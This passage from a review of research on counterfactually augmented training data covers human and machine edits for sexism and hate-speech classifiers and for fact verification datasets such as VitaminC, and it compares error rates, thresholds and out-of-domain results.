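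The in-domain scores for hate speech suggest why the baseline transfers so badly. Logistic regression scores 0.92 on the originals using only which words each text contains, so either single words nearly determine the labels or the test texts closely resemble the training texts. Both are plausible with a small team of writers. Vidgen and colleagues found that some annotators had been reusing sentence templates, changing only the target group, and that accuracy dropped substantially on texts by people who had written none of the training data. With edits in the training set, logistic regression scores only 0.72 in domain, as expected if the edits cancel such cues.

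In Samory and colleagues' sexism data, "Kat", the name of a television host, was one of the words most strongly associated with the non-sexist label, because many tweets abused her without being sexist. After training with edits, "Kat" was no longer among the top five, but gender words had gained weight. The coefficient for "man" rose from 2.05 to 2.80 and that for "girl" from 2.94 to 3.28, while "women", previously outside the top five, reached 3.19.

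### Why one-sided edits strengthen gender words

When every seed has an edit with the opposite label, any word the editors leave alone ends up balanced. One-sided editing does only half of this. Suppose a word appears in a share α of sexist texts and β of ordinary non-sexist ones, and that edits replace half of the non-sexist texts. If the word appears in a share ε of the edits, the gap between the two classes changes from α − β to

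α − (β + ε)/2.

If editors never change the word, ε equals α and the gap halves. If they usually remove it, ε may be smaller than β, which would widen the gap. For example, if gender words appeared in 90% of sexist texts, 40% of ordinary non-sexist texts and 20% of edits, the gap would grow from 50 to 60 percentage points.

Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a gender word is a causal feature. A statement is usually sexist because it combines a hostile or belittling claim with a gender, and neither is enough alone. Three invented sentences show the problem:

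| Sentence | Belittling claim | Gender word | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women can't drive" | Yes | Yes | Sexist |
| "Robots can't drive" | Yes | No | Not sexist |
| "Women can drive" | No | Yes | Not sexist |

Changing "women" to "robots" in a sexist sentence teaches a classifier that the gender word matters. But without non-sexist sentences about women, the classifier can fit the data by treating any mention of women as sexist. Editing the claim and keeping the gender word supplies those sentences, though a classifier trained with only that kind of edit could still flag insults to robots as sexist.

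### Construct-driven and construct-agnostic edits

Sen and colleagues sorted the edits in a similar way. They called an edit construct-driven if it changed the words that express the construct being measured, which they took to be gender words for sexism and identity terms for hate speech. They called all other edits construct-agnostic, including those that add a negation or a hedge such as "maybe".

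They sorted thousands of edits automatically by comparing each edit with its original and looking up the added or removed words in word lists. In a hand check of 100 pairs, 89 were sorted correctly. The mistakes included misspelled slurs and edits that put an insult in quotation marks and attributed it to someone else's graffiti. One edit can match several lists, so the rows below don't add up to 100%.

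| Edits | Gender words | Identity terms | Emotion words | Negation | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 79% | 15% | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| Hate speech | 21% | 23% | 55% | 16% | 13% |

The sexism editors mostly changed who a sentence was about, while the hate-speech editors more often changed what the sentence said about them. This fits the instructions, since only the hate-speech editors were told to vary their edits.

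The researchers then trained BERT on data in which edits made up 10% to 20% of the total, using either one type of edit or an equal mixture. For sexism, construct-driven edits gave the best out-of-domain scores, especially at the higher proportions. For hate speech, the mixture did best. Sen and colleagues had expected construct-driven edits to do best on both tasks. The hate-speech result better fits Joshi and He's argument for variety, though the sexism result shows that a narrow kind of edit can also help.

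The paper also examined which words the logistic regression relied on most. Classifiers trained with CAD ranked more gender words, slurs and emotion words near the top, and the paper concludes that they depended less on artifacts. This is partly circular, because the lists that defined these "core" words also identified construct-driven edits. When editors keep removing gender words, the classifier gives those words more weight, which raises the score on this measure. The advantage shrank for sentiment and sexism when the list was instead drawn from words that appeared in both data sources and were informative about the labels in the new one. For hate speech, it reversed further down the ranking.

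### Harmless posts that mention gender or identity

A classifier that puts more weight on the word "women" may wrongly flag a woman's account of being harassed. To test for this, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, kept only the out-of-domain posts that contained a gender word (for sexism) or an identity term (for hate speech). They also used HateCheck, but tested the sexism classifiers only on its posts about women. Each cell below gives the figure for originals first, then the one for CAD. A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses.

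| Test posts | Classifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, with gender words | BERT | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| | Logistic regression | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| Hate speech, with identity terms | BERT | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| | Logistic regression | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% | 0.40 → 0.58 |
| HateCheck, posts about women | BERT | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 0.49 → 0.53 |
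| | Logistic regression | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| HateCheck, all posts | BERT | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% | 0.67 → 0.88 |
| | Logistic regression | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% | 0.52 → 0.61 |

CAD raises the false positive rate in seven of the eight rows. The exception is BERT on hate speech in HateCheck, where the false positive and false negative rates both fall steeply.

Macro F1 doesn't show how bad the trade-off can be in practice, because these test sets contain a much larger share of harmful posts than a real platform does. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts with gender words are sexist. At the rates in the top row, BERT trained on the originals would catch 36 of them and wrongly flag about 1,580 harmless posts, while BERT trained on CAD would catch 67 and wrongly flag about 3,660.

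### How much of the change is a lower threshold

A classifier gives each post a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sexist posts but also flags more harmless ones, even if the classifier has learned nothing new. The two papers report results at only one threshold per classifier, so they don't separate this effect from a better ability to tell sexist posts from harmless ones.

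The class counts allow a rough check of whether CAD only makes BERT flag more posts. Of the 2,224 test posts with gender words, 53% are sexist. BERT trained on originals flags about 27% of all 2,224 posts, and BERT trained on CAD flags about 53%. If the baseline also flagged a random quarter of the posts it had not flagged, its false positive rate would rise to 37%, the same as with CAD, and it would miss 48% of the sexist posts. BERT with CAD misses only 33%, so it is doing more than flagging extra posts at random.

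Lowering the baseline's threshold would do better than random flagging, though, because it would add the unflagged posts with the highest scores. If scores in each class follow normal distributions with the same spread, a baseline with a 37% false positive rate would miss about 38% of sexist posts and have a macro F1 of about 0.62. The lower threshold would then account for roughly two-thirds of the improvement from 0.57 to 0.65. For hate speech, the same adjustment leaves the baseline at about 0.59, so BERT's rise from 0.60 to 0.65 must come from better separation of hateful and non-hateful posts.

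The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5. The table gives estimates for BERT, calculated from the published error rates with the same assumption about normal distributions. The last row covers in-domain posts with gender words, for which the false positive rate rose from 21% to 41% and the false negative rate fell from 17% to 9%.

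| Test posts | Actually harmful | Flagged: originals → CAD | Estimated AUC: originals → CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, with gender words | 53% | 27% → 53% | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Hate speech, with identity terms | 42% | 44% → 57% | 0.64 → 0.73 |
| HateCheck, posts about women | 73% | 40% → 56% | 0.58 → 0.57 |
| HateCheck, all posts | 69% | 52% → 62% | 0.78 → 0.96 |
| Sexism in domain, with gender words | 57% | 56% → 69% | 0.89 → 0.87 |

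Training on CAD increases the share of posts flagged in every row. The estimated AUC rises slightly on one sexism test and falls slightly on the other two, but it improves clearly on both hate speech tests. Each estimate is calculated from a single pair of error rates, so an AUC computed from the classifiers' scores could differ by a few points.

The in-domain row is the best evidence that CAD makes the sexism classifier flag too many posts. The baseline flags almost exactly the right share there, so the extra flags can't be correcting for under-flagging. Heavier weights on gender words would produce this result. Every post in the subset contains such a word, so in a bag-of-words classifier the extra weight raises every score, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. The label mix may also contribute, since 50% of the CAD training set was sexist, compared with 44% of the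 available original texts.

Tuning the classifier's threshold on a few hundred labelled posts from the new source may be a simple way to undo much of the over-flagging, but the same tuning could also give the baseline most of the benefit that CAD brings for sexism.

### The exception on HateCheck

To find out why BERT's false positives fell on HateCheck, Sen and colleagues read posts that only the baseline had got wrong, including praise such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Over half of the hate-speech edits change emotion words, so BERT was trained on many pairs in which the group stayed the same and the attitude changed. The sexism edits contain few such pairs. Logistic regression was trained on the same hate-speech edits, but its false positives rose, probably because it adds the weights of "adore" and "Muslims" separately and can't represent how they combine.

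Comparing the edit types supports this explanation. With BERT, construct-driven edits produced the highest false positive rate on HateCheck for both tasks. For hate speech, the mixture reduced false positives without lowering F1.

HateCheck may overstate the benefit of the hate-speech edits, however. In the second round, Vidgen and colleagues gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, including counter-speech, negation and harmless uses of swear words, and HateCheck tests many of the same weaknesses. They warn that HateCheck may not be a truly independent test, although they found only 21 matching texts. On ordinary tweets with identity terms, the same BERT classifier's false positives rose from 36% to 43%.

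### More test sets

The 2021 results came from only one ordinary out-of-domain set per task, so they could have depended on a lucky choice of set. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) largely removed this worry in *People Make Better Edits*, which also compared human edits with machine-written ones. They trained RoBERTa on a mix of human edits and originals, keeping the total size fixed, and tested it on three outside sets for sexism, four for hate speech, and HateCheck. Training on CAD beat training on the same amount of original data on nearly all of these sets.

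The sexism sets also help with the question of thresholds, because two of them contain relatively few sexist posts (11% and 24%), and over-flagging lowers scores more on such data. If BERT made errors at the same rates on the 11% set as in the gender-word test, CAD would lower its macro F1 from about 0.57 to 0.52. The widespread gains with RoBERTa therefore suggest that CAD improved RoBERTa's ability to distinguish sexist posts from others more than it improved BERT's. However, every test of sexism and hate speech so far uses the same two collections of edits, and largely the same team ran the comparisons, so a third collection would be more informative than a ninth test set.

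### Why CAD does better here than in inference

The baselines probably explain much of the result. A name like "Kat" predicts a label in one collection of tweets but is useless in the next, so a classifier that stops relying on it loses no accuracy out of domain. Ignoring any cues that SNLI and MNLI share would hurt out-of-domain accuracy more.

How much of a task's relevant vocabulary the edits cover may also matter. Gender words and emotion words are small vocabularies that recur in every source, and editors changed gender words in four-fifths of the sexism edits. Even a crude rule based on gender words transfers fairly well. Samory and colleagues flagged every tweet that contained one and reached a macro F1 of 73% on the older labels for the same tweets. Natural language inference has no comparable short list of words.

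Sen and colleagues also used one edit per original instead of the four in the full inference set, which may have helped. The hate-speech annotators had training, explicit instructions to make diverse edits, and several months to learn the task. Nobody has given inference editors the same conditions, so differences between the editors may partly explain the difference between the tasks.

Finally, the sexism baseline flagged about half as many posts as it should have, so anything that made it flag more, including CAD, would have raised its macro F1. In inference, a general shift towards one label would usually lower accuracy, because the MNLI test has three labels in nearly equal numbers.

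### German, and work since 2025

*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) provides the best evidence in another language. The researchers collected about 11,000 German texts in four rounds. In the last round, nine annotators edited texts that the current classifier had labelled wrongly or with low confidence, producing 1,253 edits with the opposite label. To compare the rounds fairly, the researchers trained a German ELECTRA classifier on existing hate-speech data plus 800 texts, taken either from a single round or from all four.

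The table gives accuracy on some German HateCheck categories before the additions, then the change in percentage points. Annotators wrote the "new texts" freely in the first round.

| Category | Before | 800 new texts | 800 mostly edited texts | 800 from all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 93.6% | −7.9 | −37.9 | −7.1 |
| Implicit insults | 74.5% | −3.4 | −30.3 | +3.4 |
| Strong negative emotion | 99.3% | −5.0 | −16.4 | −3.6 |
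| Hate expressed with a slur | 92.5% | +1.7 | +1.7 | +5.8 |
| Harmless swearing | 96.0% | +4.0 | +3.0 | +4.0 |

Here the edits make the classifier more likely to predict "not hate", the opposite of their effect in English. This may be partly because only 39% of the texts in the editing round were hateful. But the label mix can't fully explain it, because under 2% of the newspaper sentences were hateful, yet training on them lowered accuracy on direct threats less than the edits did (by 27.1 points).

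A likelier cause is that the classifier received the edits without their originals. When an editor changes the target of a threat from a minority to an unprotected target, the threatening words stay and the label becomes "not hate". Without the original, in which the same words are labelled "hate", the classifier learns to associate threats with "not hate". Mixing the rounds avoided most of the damage, perhaps because it brought back some hateful texts with similar wording and reduced the number of edits.

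More recent projects mostly use machine-written edits. *Labels or Input?* (2025) describes a system that turns hateful memes into neutral ones, and people who reviewed 200 of the pairs generally rated them as high quality. Like the sexism edits, these go only from harmful to harmless, so the same arithmetic applies to any word or image that the system tends to remove.

*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used language models to swap one social group for another in Dutch posts, producing two sets of about 15,000 and 22,000 altered posts. These edits are meant to assess fairness, not to reverse the label. They could complement CAD in training, because a classifier trained on the same sentence about several groups, always with the same label, should be less likely to treat any one group's name as evidence of hate.

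Identity swaps also reveal errors in current language models that overall accuracy does not show. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four prompted models on HateCheck, including DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview. All four exceeded 95% balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless posts. By the same measure, calculated from its error rates, BERT reaches about 90% when trained on CAD and about 71% when trained on originals. HateCheck has been public for years, so it may have been in the newer models' training data.

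Wang and Song then compared 421 sentence templates that HateCheck repeats for seven groups. When the sentences were identical except for the group named, most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared, but differences in misses remained. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the statement about women but correctly labelled the same statement about another group. In 22 of these, its explanation described the statement about women as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but described the matching statement as an attack on a protected group. Adding a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

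## Fact verification with revised evidence

Training on pairs in which people have revised the evidence makes fact-checking models use the evidence much better. On tests designed to detect models that don't use the evidence, models trained on VitaminC, the largest dataset of this kind, outperform models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. But on claims collected from the internet, models trained on VitaminC usually do worse than models trained on FEVER, an older dataset with fewer than half as many training examples.

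### Why the evidence is the better place to edit

The label in fact checking depends on how a claim relates to its evidence, but FEVER's annotators wrote and altered only the claims, and many labels can be predicted from the claims' wording. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone and reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Claims containing "did not" were refuted 83% of the time. When the only options are supported and refuted, RoBERTa reaches 79.1% accuracy without evidence and 92.2% with it, according to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020).

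Editing the claims could add more cues of this sort, as happened with "not" in the edited SNLI hypotheses. If editors instead keep the claim and revise the evidence until the verdict changes, a model that uses only the claim can be right at most half the time. Premise edits had a similar effect on hypothesis-only models on SNLI.

In 2019, Schuster and colleagues used this idea for a test set. For example, one FEVER claim wrongly calls Telemundo an English-language network, and the evidence paired with it describes a Spanish-language one. The researchers wrote new evidence describing an English-language network and a new claim calling it Spanish-language. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, two supported and two refuted. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the newly written pairs. The researchers thought a training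 set of this kind would be too expensive.

### How VitaminC works

Two years later, *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) avoided much of the expense by using edits that Wikipedia volunteers had already made. The researchers collected about 200 million revisions and used a BERT classifier to pick out the edited sentences most likely to involve a change of fact. Annotators examined 304,671 of these and found 107,056 factual changes. The rest were rewordings, such as "stringent" becoming "drastic".

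A group of 70 native English speakers then wrote two short claims for each change where possible, one true only of the old sentence and one true only of the new. In this example, the sentence gives sales of Toyota's Prius cars:

| Claim | Old evidence: 4.7 million sold, 66.8% of the total | New evidence: 5.264 million sold, 65.4% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Prius sold less than 5 million units, over 65.5% of the total | Supported | Refuted |
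| Prius sold more than 5 million units, less than 65.5% of the total | Refuted | Supported |

The first claim fits the old sentence because 4.7 million is below 5 million and 66.8% is above 65.5%. Both comparisons fail with the new sentence. The claim is unchanged, so a model can determine the right verdict only from the figures in the evidence.

This design removes more cues than ordinary CAD. In the earlier SNLI example, "eating" and "drinking" still predicted the label after editing because each appeared under only one label. Here every word of both claims and both evidence sentences, including the words that changed, appears once under each label. A bag-of-words classifier would therefore learn nothing, and even if a writer always put "not" in the second claim, the word would not predict the label.

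The balance is incomplete. When a revision only added or deleted information, annotators wrote one claim, and one version of the evidence neither supported nor refuted it. The 107,056 revisions produced 325,724 pairs, or about three each, so only about half of the revisions can have produced all four pairs. In the other cases only the claims are balanced, because the sentence containing the extra fact always supports the claim.

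Another 163,180 pairs came from FEVER. Following the method used for the 2019 test set, annotators edited FEVER evidence to reverse the verdict and wrote an opposing claim. These "synthetic" revisions are the part of VitaminC most like crowdsourced CAD. In a check of 2,000 pairs from both parts, annotators agreed about as well as they had for FEVER, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement).

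### Results on contrastive and adversarial tests

Schuster and colleagues measured sensitivity to evidence by giving models FEVER claims with contrasting evidence and counting how often the verdict changed. ALBERT-base changed its verdict 56% of the time after training on FEVER and 86% of the time after training on both FEVER and VitaminC. The count includes changes to a wrong verdict, so accuracy is a better measure. The table gives results for the larger ALBERT-xlarge.

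| Test | Trained on FEVER | Trained on VitaminC | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with contrasting evidence | 64.6 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| VitaminC, real revisions | 58.6 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| VitaminC, synthetic revisions | 84.2 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| FEVER | 96.5 | 76.0 | 96.1 |
| Symmetric test from 2019 | 87.1 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Adversarial fact checking | 72.6 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Adversarial inference (ANLI) | 36.0 | 42.7 | 40.3 |

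The FEVER-trained model finds the real revisions much harder than the synthetic ones, and training on VitaminC helps most with the real ones. Part of the difficulty may come from the labels. In about a fifth of the real test pairs, the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim but closely resembles evidence that would. The synthetic test has no such pairs. Both test sets were collected the same way as the training data, so they don't measure how well the model handles evidence from other sources.

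The ten-point gain on adversarial fact checking is more independent evidence, but competitors wrote those claims specifically to make models trained on FEVER fail, so the test may favour any good training set with different weaknesses from FEVER's. Adding FEVER to VitaminC lowered accuracy on this test for all three models in the study, by 11 points for BERT.

Even after a gain of about seven points on ANLI, which has three labels, the model scores less than ten points above chance. BERT does not improve on ANLI, scoring 34.5% after training on FEVER and 33.2% after training on VitaminC.

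VitaminC also seems to transfer better than FEVER to ordinary inference. ALBERT-xlarge reached 79% on MNLI after training on VitaminC alone, compared with 38% after training on FEVER. The 38% looks like an anomaly, however, because BERT reached 61.9% after training on FEVER, only five points below its score with VitaminC.

### Dataset size and claims from the internet

VitaminC has 370,653 training pairs, about two and a half times as many as FEVER. Schuster and colleagues repeated examples from the smaller datasets so that every model had the same number of training updates, but the repeated examples added no new information.

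The VitaminC paper's better control fixes the training set at 100,000 supported and refuted pairs and varies the proportions of the two datasets. Accuracy on the adversarial and symmetric tests kept rising as VitaminC's share grew, so size alone doesn't explain its advantage on those tests. The result is more impressive because VitaminC repeats its claims and much of its evidence, so a set of that size contains fewer independent texts.

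In *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023) trained RoBERTa-large on one dataset at a time and tested it on others, some of which contain claims that people made on websites and forums or that experts wrote. This test matters more for practical fact checking. The F1 scores below are listed first for training on FEVER, then for training on VitaminC. COVID-Fact and FAVIQ have no undecided claims.

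| Test claims | Three labels: FEVER / VitaminC | Supported or refuted only: FEVER / VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (Climate-FEVER) | 48.7 / 44.4 | 80.2 / 54.6 |
| Science (SciFact) | 56.2 / 50.6 | 87.4 / 69.3 |
| Health (PubHealth) | 21.6 / 22.0 | 58.3 / 55.3 |
| COVID-19 (COVID-Fact) | – | 64.0 / 70.3 |
| Users' questions turned into claims (FAVIQ) | – | 61.6 / 63.0 |

Models trained on FEVER do better on most of these tests, by as much as 26 points, even though FEVER is much smaller than VitaminC. VitaminC's clearest advantage is on COVID-19, the subject of about 15% of its real claims. When Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 150 examples from the target dataset, the FEVER models scored two to eight points higher on all five tests they tried.

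They also compared the datasets at 800 training examples each and found them almost equal. That comparison is uninformative because the VitaminC model scored 20.0 on SciFact and 25.0 on PubHealth, which is what a model would get by answering "supported" every time. The study doesn't include a model trained on FEVER and VitaminC together, the closest equivalent to training on CAD with its seeds.

It is unclear why FEVER transfers better. Its give-away phrases may also be informative in claims from the internet, in which case a model loses accuracy by ignoring them. Or VitaminC's evidence may be too uniform. It is nearly always a single sentence on exactly the claim's subject, while evidence for a claim about climate or medicine may be only loosely related to the claim.

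### Why VitaminC looks better than crowdsourced CAD

VitaminC differs from the edited SNLI pairs in several ways at once:

| | Edited SNLI pairs | VitaminC, real revisions | VitaminC, synthetic revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, including originals | About 11,300 | 325,724 | 163,180 |
| Who changed the text | Crowdworkers given a target label | Wikipedia editors, for their own reasons | Annotators told to reverse the verdict |
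| Text changed | Premise or hypothesis | Evidence | Evidence |
| Claims about quantities | Not counted | 48% | 9% |
| Claims about people, places and other entities | Not counted | 23% | 58% |

Any of these could matter. A larger set covers more facts, and Wikipedia's editors weren't looking for the quickest way to flip a label. But nearly half the real claims concern numbers, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. The two parts emphasize different things, so combining them probably helps. Writing two opposed claims also balances the edited words, which the SNLI edits did not do.

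Schuster and colleagues attribute their results to the contrast between the two versions of the evidence, but they didn't test its effect separately. They report no model trained on only one version of each sentence, which would show whether the pairing matters, or on the real or synthetic part alone, which would show whether natural edits are better than requested ones. They also report no model trained on a sample as small as the SNLI set.

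A simpler explanation is that the two datasets were evaluated on different kinds of tests. CAD has a poor reputation in inference because it did not beat unedited pairs on MNLI. On edited premises, which are the equivalent of revised evidence, it beat them by 20 points at equal size. VitaminC likewise does best on tests with revised evidence and poorly on claims from new sources. Much of its apparent superiority may therefore come from being tested mainly on the kind of example it contains.

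### Evidence with parts removed

Revised evidence usually points to a different verdict, but it can also be insufficient for any verdict. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) automatically deleted sentences, or optional parts of sentences such as dates and adverbs, from evidence that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had all used correctly. Crowdworkers then judged whether 3,000 of the shortened texts were still enough to decide their claims.

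The crowdworkers disagreed in 43% of cases where all three models classified the shortened evidence as sufficient, but agreed in 97% of cases where all three classified it as insufficient. The models were most accurate at detecting a missing date (63%) and least accurate at detecting a missing adverbial modifier (21%).

Training on VitaminC seems to do little to help models recognize when evidence is insufficient. For deletions of the same kind, the models wrongly judged the evidence sufficient in 51 of 200 FEVER cases and 49 of 200 VitaminC cases. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that VitaminC does help, since RoBERTa's F1 on the shortened texts was 69.1 with VitaminC and 59.1 with FEVER. But the FEVER texts included deletions of whole sentences, which were harder to detect, and VitaminC had no such deletions because its evidence is only one sentence long.

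Models trained on VitaminC were also worse at rejecting evidence taken from another claim. They classified it as insufficient 70% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 85% for models trained on FEVER.

Deletion is easy to automate, so the researchers also used it to make training data without paying annotators. They labelled a shortened text "not enough information" if both of the models not being trained judged it insufficient. They also added an irrelevant sentence to some evidence and kept the original label. With these additions, RoBERTa's F1 rose by 7 to 12 points on the shortened texts across three datasets, but by less than one point on the ordinary tests. The additions also made the training set larger, but the large gain on shortened texts and small change elsewhere suggest that the content of the new examples mattered more than their number.

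Newer systems still have this problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that in a recent fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) adds that what a model learns about insufficiency depends on how a dataset's builders made the evidence insufficient. This fits the results for VitaminC, whose undecided pairs come from small changes to relevant sentences.

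### Changing the number in the claim or in the evidence

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) directly compared edits to claims with edits to evidence. They started from QuanTemp, a set of real claims containing numbers, and automatically changed the numbers in six ways, such as writing them as words, turning them into ranges or replacing them at random. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters by training a small set of added weights.

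The 8-billion-parameter model trained only on the original claims recognised 95.8% of the true ones, but rejected 8.7% of those that a changed number had made false. Training on all six kinds of change raised the rejection rate to 97.7%. The same model without fine-tuning scored 62.8%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 74.0%.

GPT-5.4 Pro's low score comes largely from one questionable category, in which symbols replace the number ("a rate of ####") and the expected answer is "false", although such a claim is unverifiable rather than false. Without that category, GPT-5.4 Pro scores about 87% and the fine-tuned model about 97%.

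Leaving one kind of change out of training did little harm when the training set included similar kinds. Accuracy on numbers with "about" in front stayed at 97.8% even when training included none. It fell to 62.0% for numbers written as words or digits and to 13.4% for masked numbers. This supports Joshi and He's concern about narrow edits, but only for changes unlike any in the training set.

Aarnes and Setty studied edits to evidence by filtering VitaminC to real revisions that changed a number and either supported or refuted a claim about a quantity. This left 11,887 test examples, including 5,227 pairs with the same claim and opposite verdicts. In the table, a model gets a pair right only if both its verdicts are correct.

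| Fine-tuning data | VitaminC accuracy | VitaminC pairs right | Refuted claims wrongly confirmed | QuanTemp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 84.3 | 8.4 | – |
| QuanTemp, edited claims | 78.4 | 54.5 | 31.5 | 97.5 |
| VitaminC, revised evidence | 98.1 | 96.6 | 2.5 | 80.9 |
| Both | 98.3 | 97.2 | 1.7 | 98.2 |

When the evidence changed instead of the claim, the model fine-tuned on edited claims did worse than the model without fine-tuning. For example, it classified "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers are close, which works when editors have moved the claim's number away from the evidence but fails for claims with "more than" or "less than".

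Evidence length may also contribute to the loss, since QuanTemp's evidence has a median of 535 words and VitaminC's only 26. Aarnes and Setty say this difference makes their estimate of the loss conservative, but if it hurts the fine-tuned model, the estimate would be too high. But a prompt explaining how to treat thresholds recovered about half the loss, so a faulty rule for comparing numbers probably explains much of it.

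The benefit of training on VitaminC is smaller than it appears in the table. The untuned model gave no readable verdict on 5.9% of the examples, and these counted as errors. On the rest it was 96.7% accurate, so most of its seven-point deficit comes from the format of its answers. It also wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning for each example, while the fine-tuned models gave only a verdict. Fine-tuning therefore made answers shorter and more reliably readable, but it may have added little to the model's ability to compare numbers.

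A model trained on both datasets scored about half a point higher on each dataset's test than a model trained on that dataset alone, though the combined set was also twice as large. Neither kind of edit could replace the other. Similarly, BERT trained only on revised premises from SNLI was much weaker on revised hypotheses. When a task compares two texts, editing only one of them doesn't train the model to handle edits to the other.

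## Human edits compared with machine-written edits

Human edits usually train better classifiers than machine-written edits with unchecked labels. The exceptions are in sentiment, where some automatic systems have matched or beaten human edits on outside tests. Much of the human advantage seems to come from correct labels. Variety probably explains less of it, because crowdworkers and language models given the same instructions both settle into a narrow range of edits.

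### Style transfer and automatic word swaps

In their follow-up paper, Kaushik and colleagues compared human edits of film reviews with those of four style-transfer systems, programs that rewrite a text to change its tone while keeping its subject. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) then reported the same tests for edits from their own program in *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

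| Added to the 1,700 seed reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Style transfer, best of four systems | 78.4 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| Style transfer, worst of four systems | 61.8 | 62.7 | 77.1 |
| Automatic edits by Yang and colleagues | 84.7 | 83.8 | 87.9 |
| More unedited reviews | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |

Human edits beat style transfer by 4.9 to 21.5 points on Amazon and by 1.9 to 9.5 on Yelp. However, style transfer is a weak baseline. The paper says that it "often" does better than the same amount of unedited data, but it does so in only 8 of 48 comparisons, and never on Amazon. The main text describes no check that the machine rewrites changed the sentiment, so wrong labels may explain the poor scores.

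Yang and colleagues' program finds sentiment words that strongly affect a classifier's prediction, then deletes them or replaces them with opposite-sentiment words from a language model. If the prediction still doesn't change, the program swaps neutral words too. In one example, it replaces "her" with "their" because the classifier had given "her" some weight. The program can therefore target each classifier's mistakes, which a fixed set of human edits can't do. It struggles with reviews that have no explicit sentiment words, such as sarcastic ones. The paper reports no human check of the labels.

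BERT scored 1.0 to 1.4 points higher when trained with Yang and colleagues' automatic edits than with human ones. With an SVM, human edits did slightly better on Amazon and Yelp, and automatic edits did 2.9 points better on Twitter. But the scores for human edits match those of Kaushik and colleagues to the decimal, so Yang and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining the classifiers. If so, differences in tuning could explain the gap. *PairCFR* later trained BERT on the same human edits and reached 86.4% on Amazon and 89.9% on Yelp, both higher than BERT's scores with the automatic edits.

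Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on the copied figures. They scored each edit's similarity to its original using MoverScore. Human edits averaged 0.74 and never fell below 0.55, so they used 0.55 as the cut-off. BERT did 5 to 10 points worse with automatic edits below the cut-off than with those above it. Staying close to the original evidently helped, although a program that swaps single words probably also produces its least natural sentences when it swaps many of them.

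### Four editors for sexism and hate speech

In 2023, Sen and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of editors. They took the two collections of human-edited harmful language and had three programs edit the same original texts. One program, Polyjuice, makes a requested type of change but doesn't target a particular label. They gave the other two, Flan-T5 (a small open model) and ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), prompts similar to the crowdworkers' instructions, including the request to change as little as possible.

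Every training set had the same number of texts. As in the team's 2021 study, edits made up half of each augmented hate speech set and a quarter of each augmented sexism set. Another set mixed edits from all four editors. The researchers trained RoBERTa five times on each set and tested it on several outside datasets.

Human edits gave the best average result for hate speech, and the mixture gave the best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close to the human ones, especially for sexism, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly on both tasks. An SVM and a fine-tuned Flan-T5 classifier showed broadly similar trends.

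The mixture's success is weak evidence that combining editors helps. The researchers tested its lead over ChatGPT's edits for statistical significance, but not its lead over human edits. Their tests also don't account for variation between training runs. Each test compares one pair of trained models on thousands of posts, where a very small difference can be significant.

The editors differed greatly in how much text they changed and how often they succeeded. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for sexism and the second is for hate speech. The maximum similarity is 1, for texts with the same meaning.

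| Editor | Average tokens changed | Similarity to the original | Label failed to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 / 6.7 | 0.81 / 0.73 | Failures already removed |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 / 14.5 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 14% / 42% |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 0.91 / 0.86 | About 79% / 84%, with Polyjuice |
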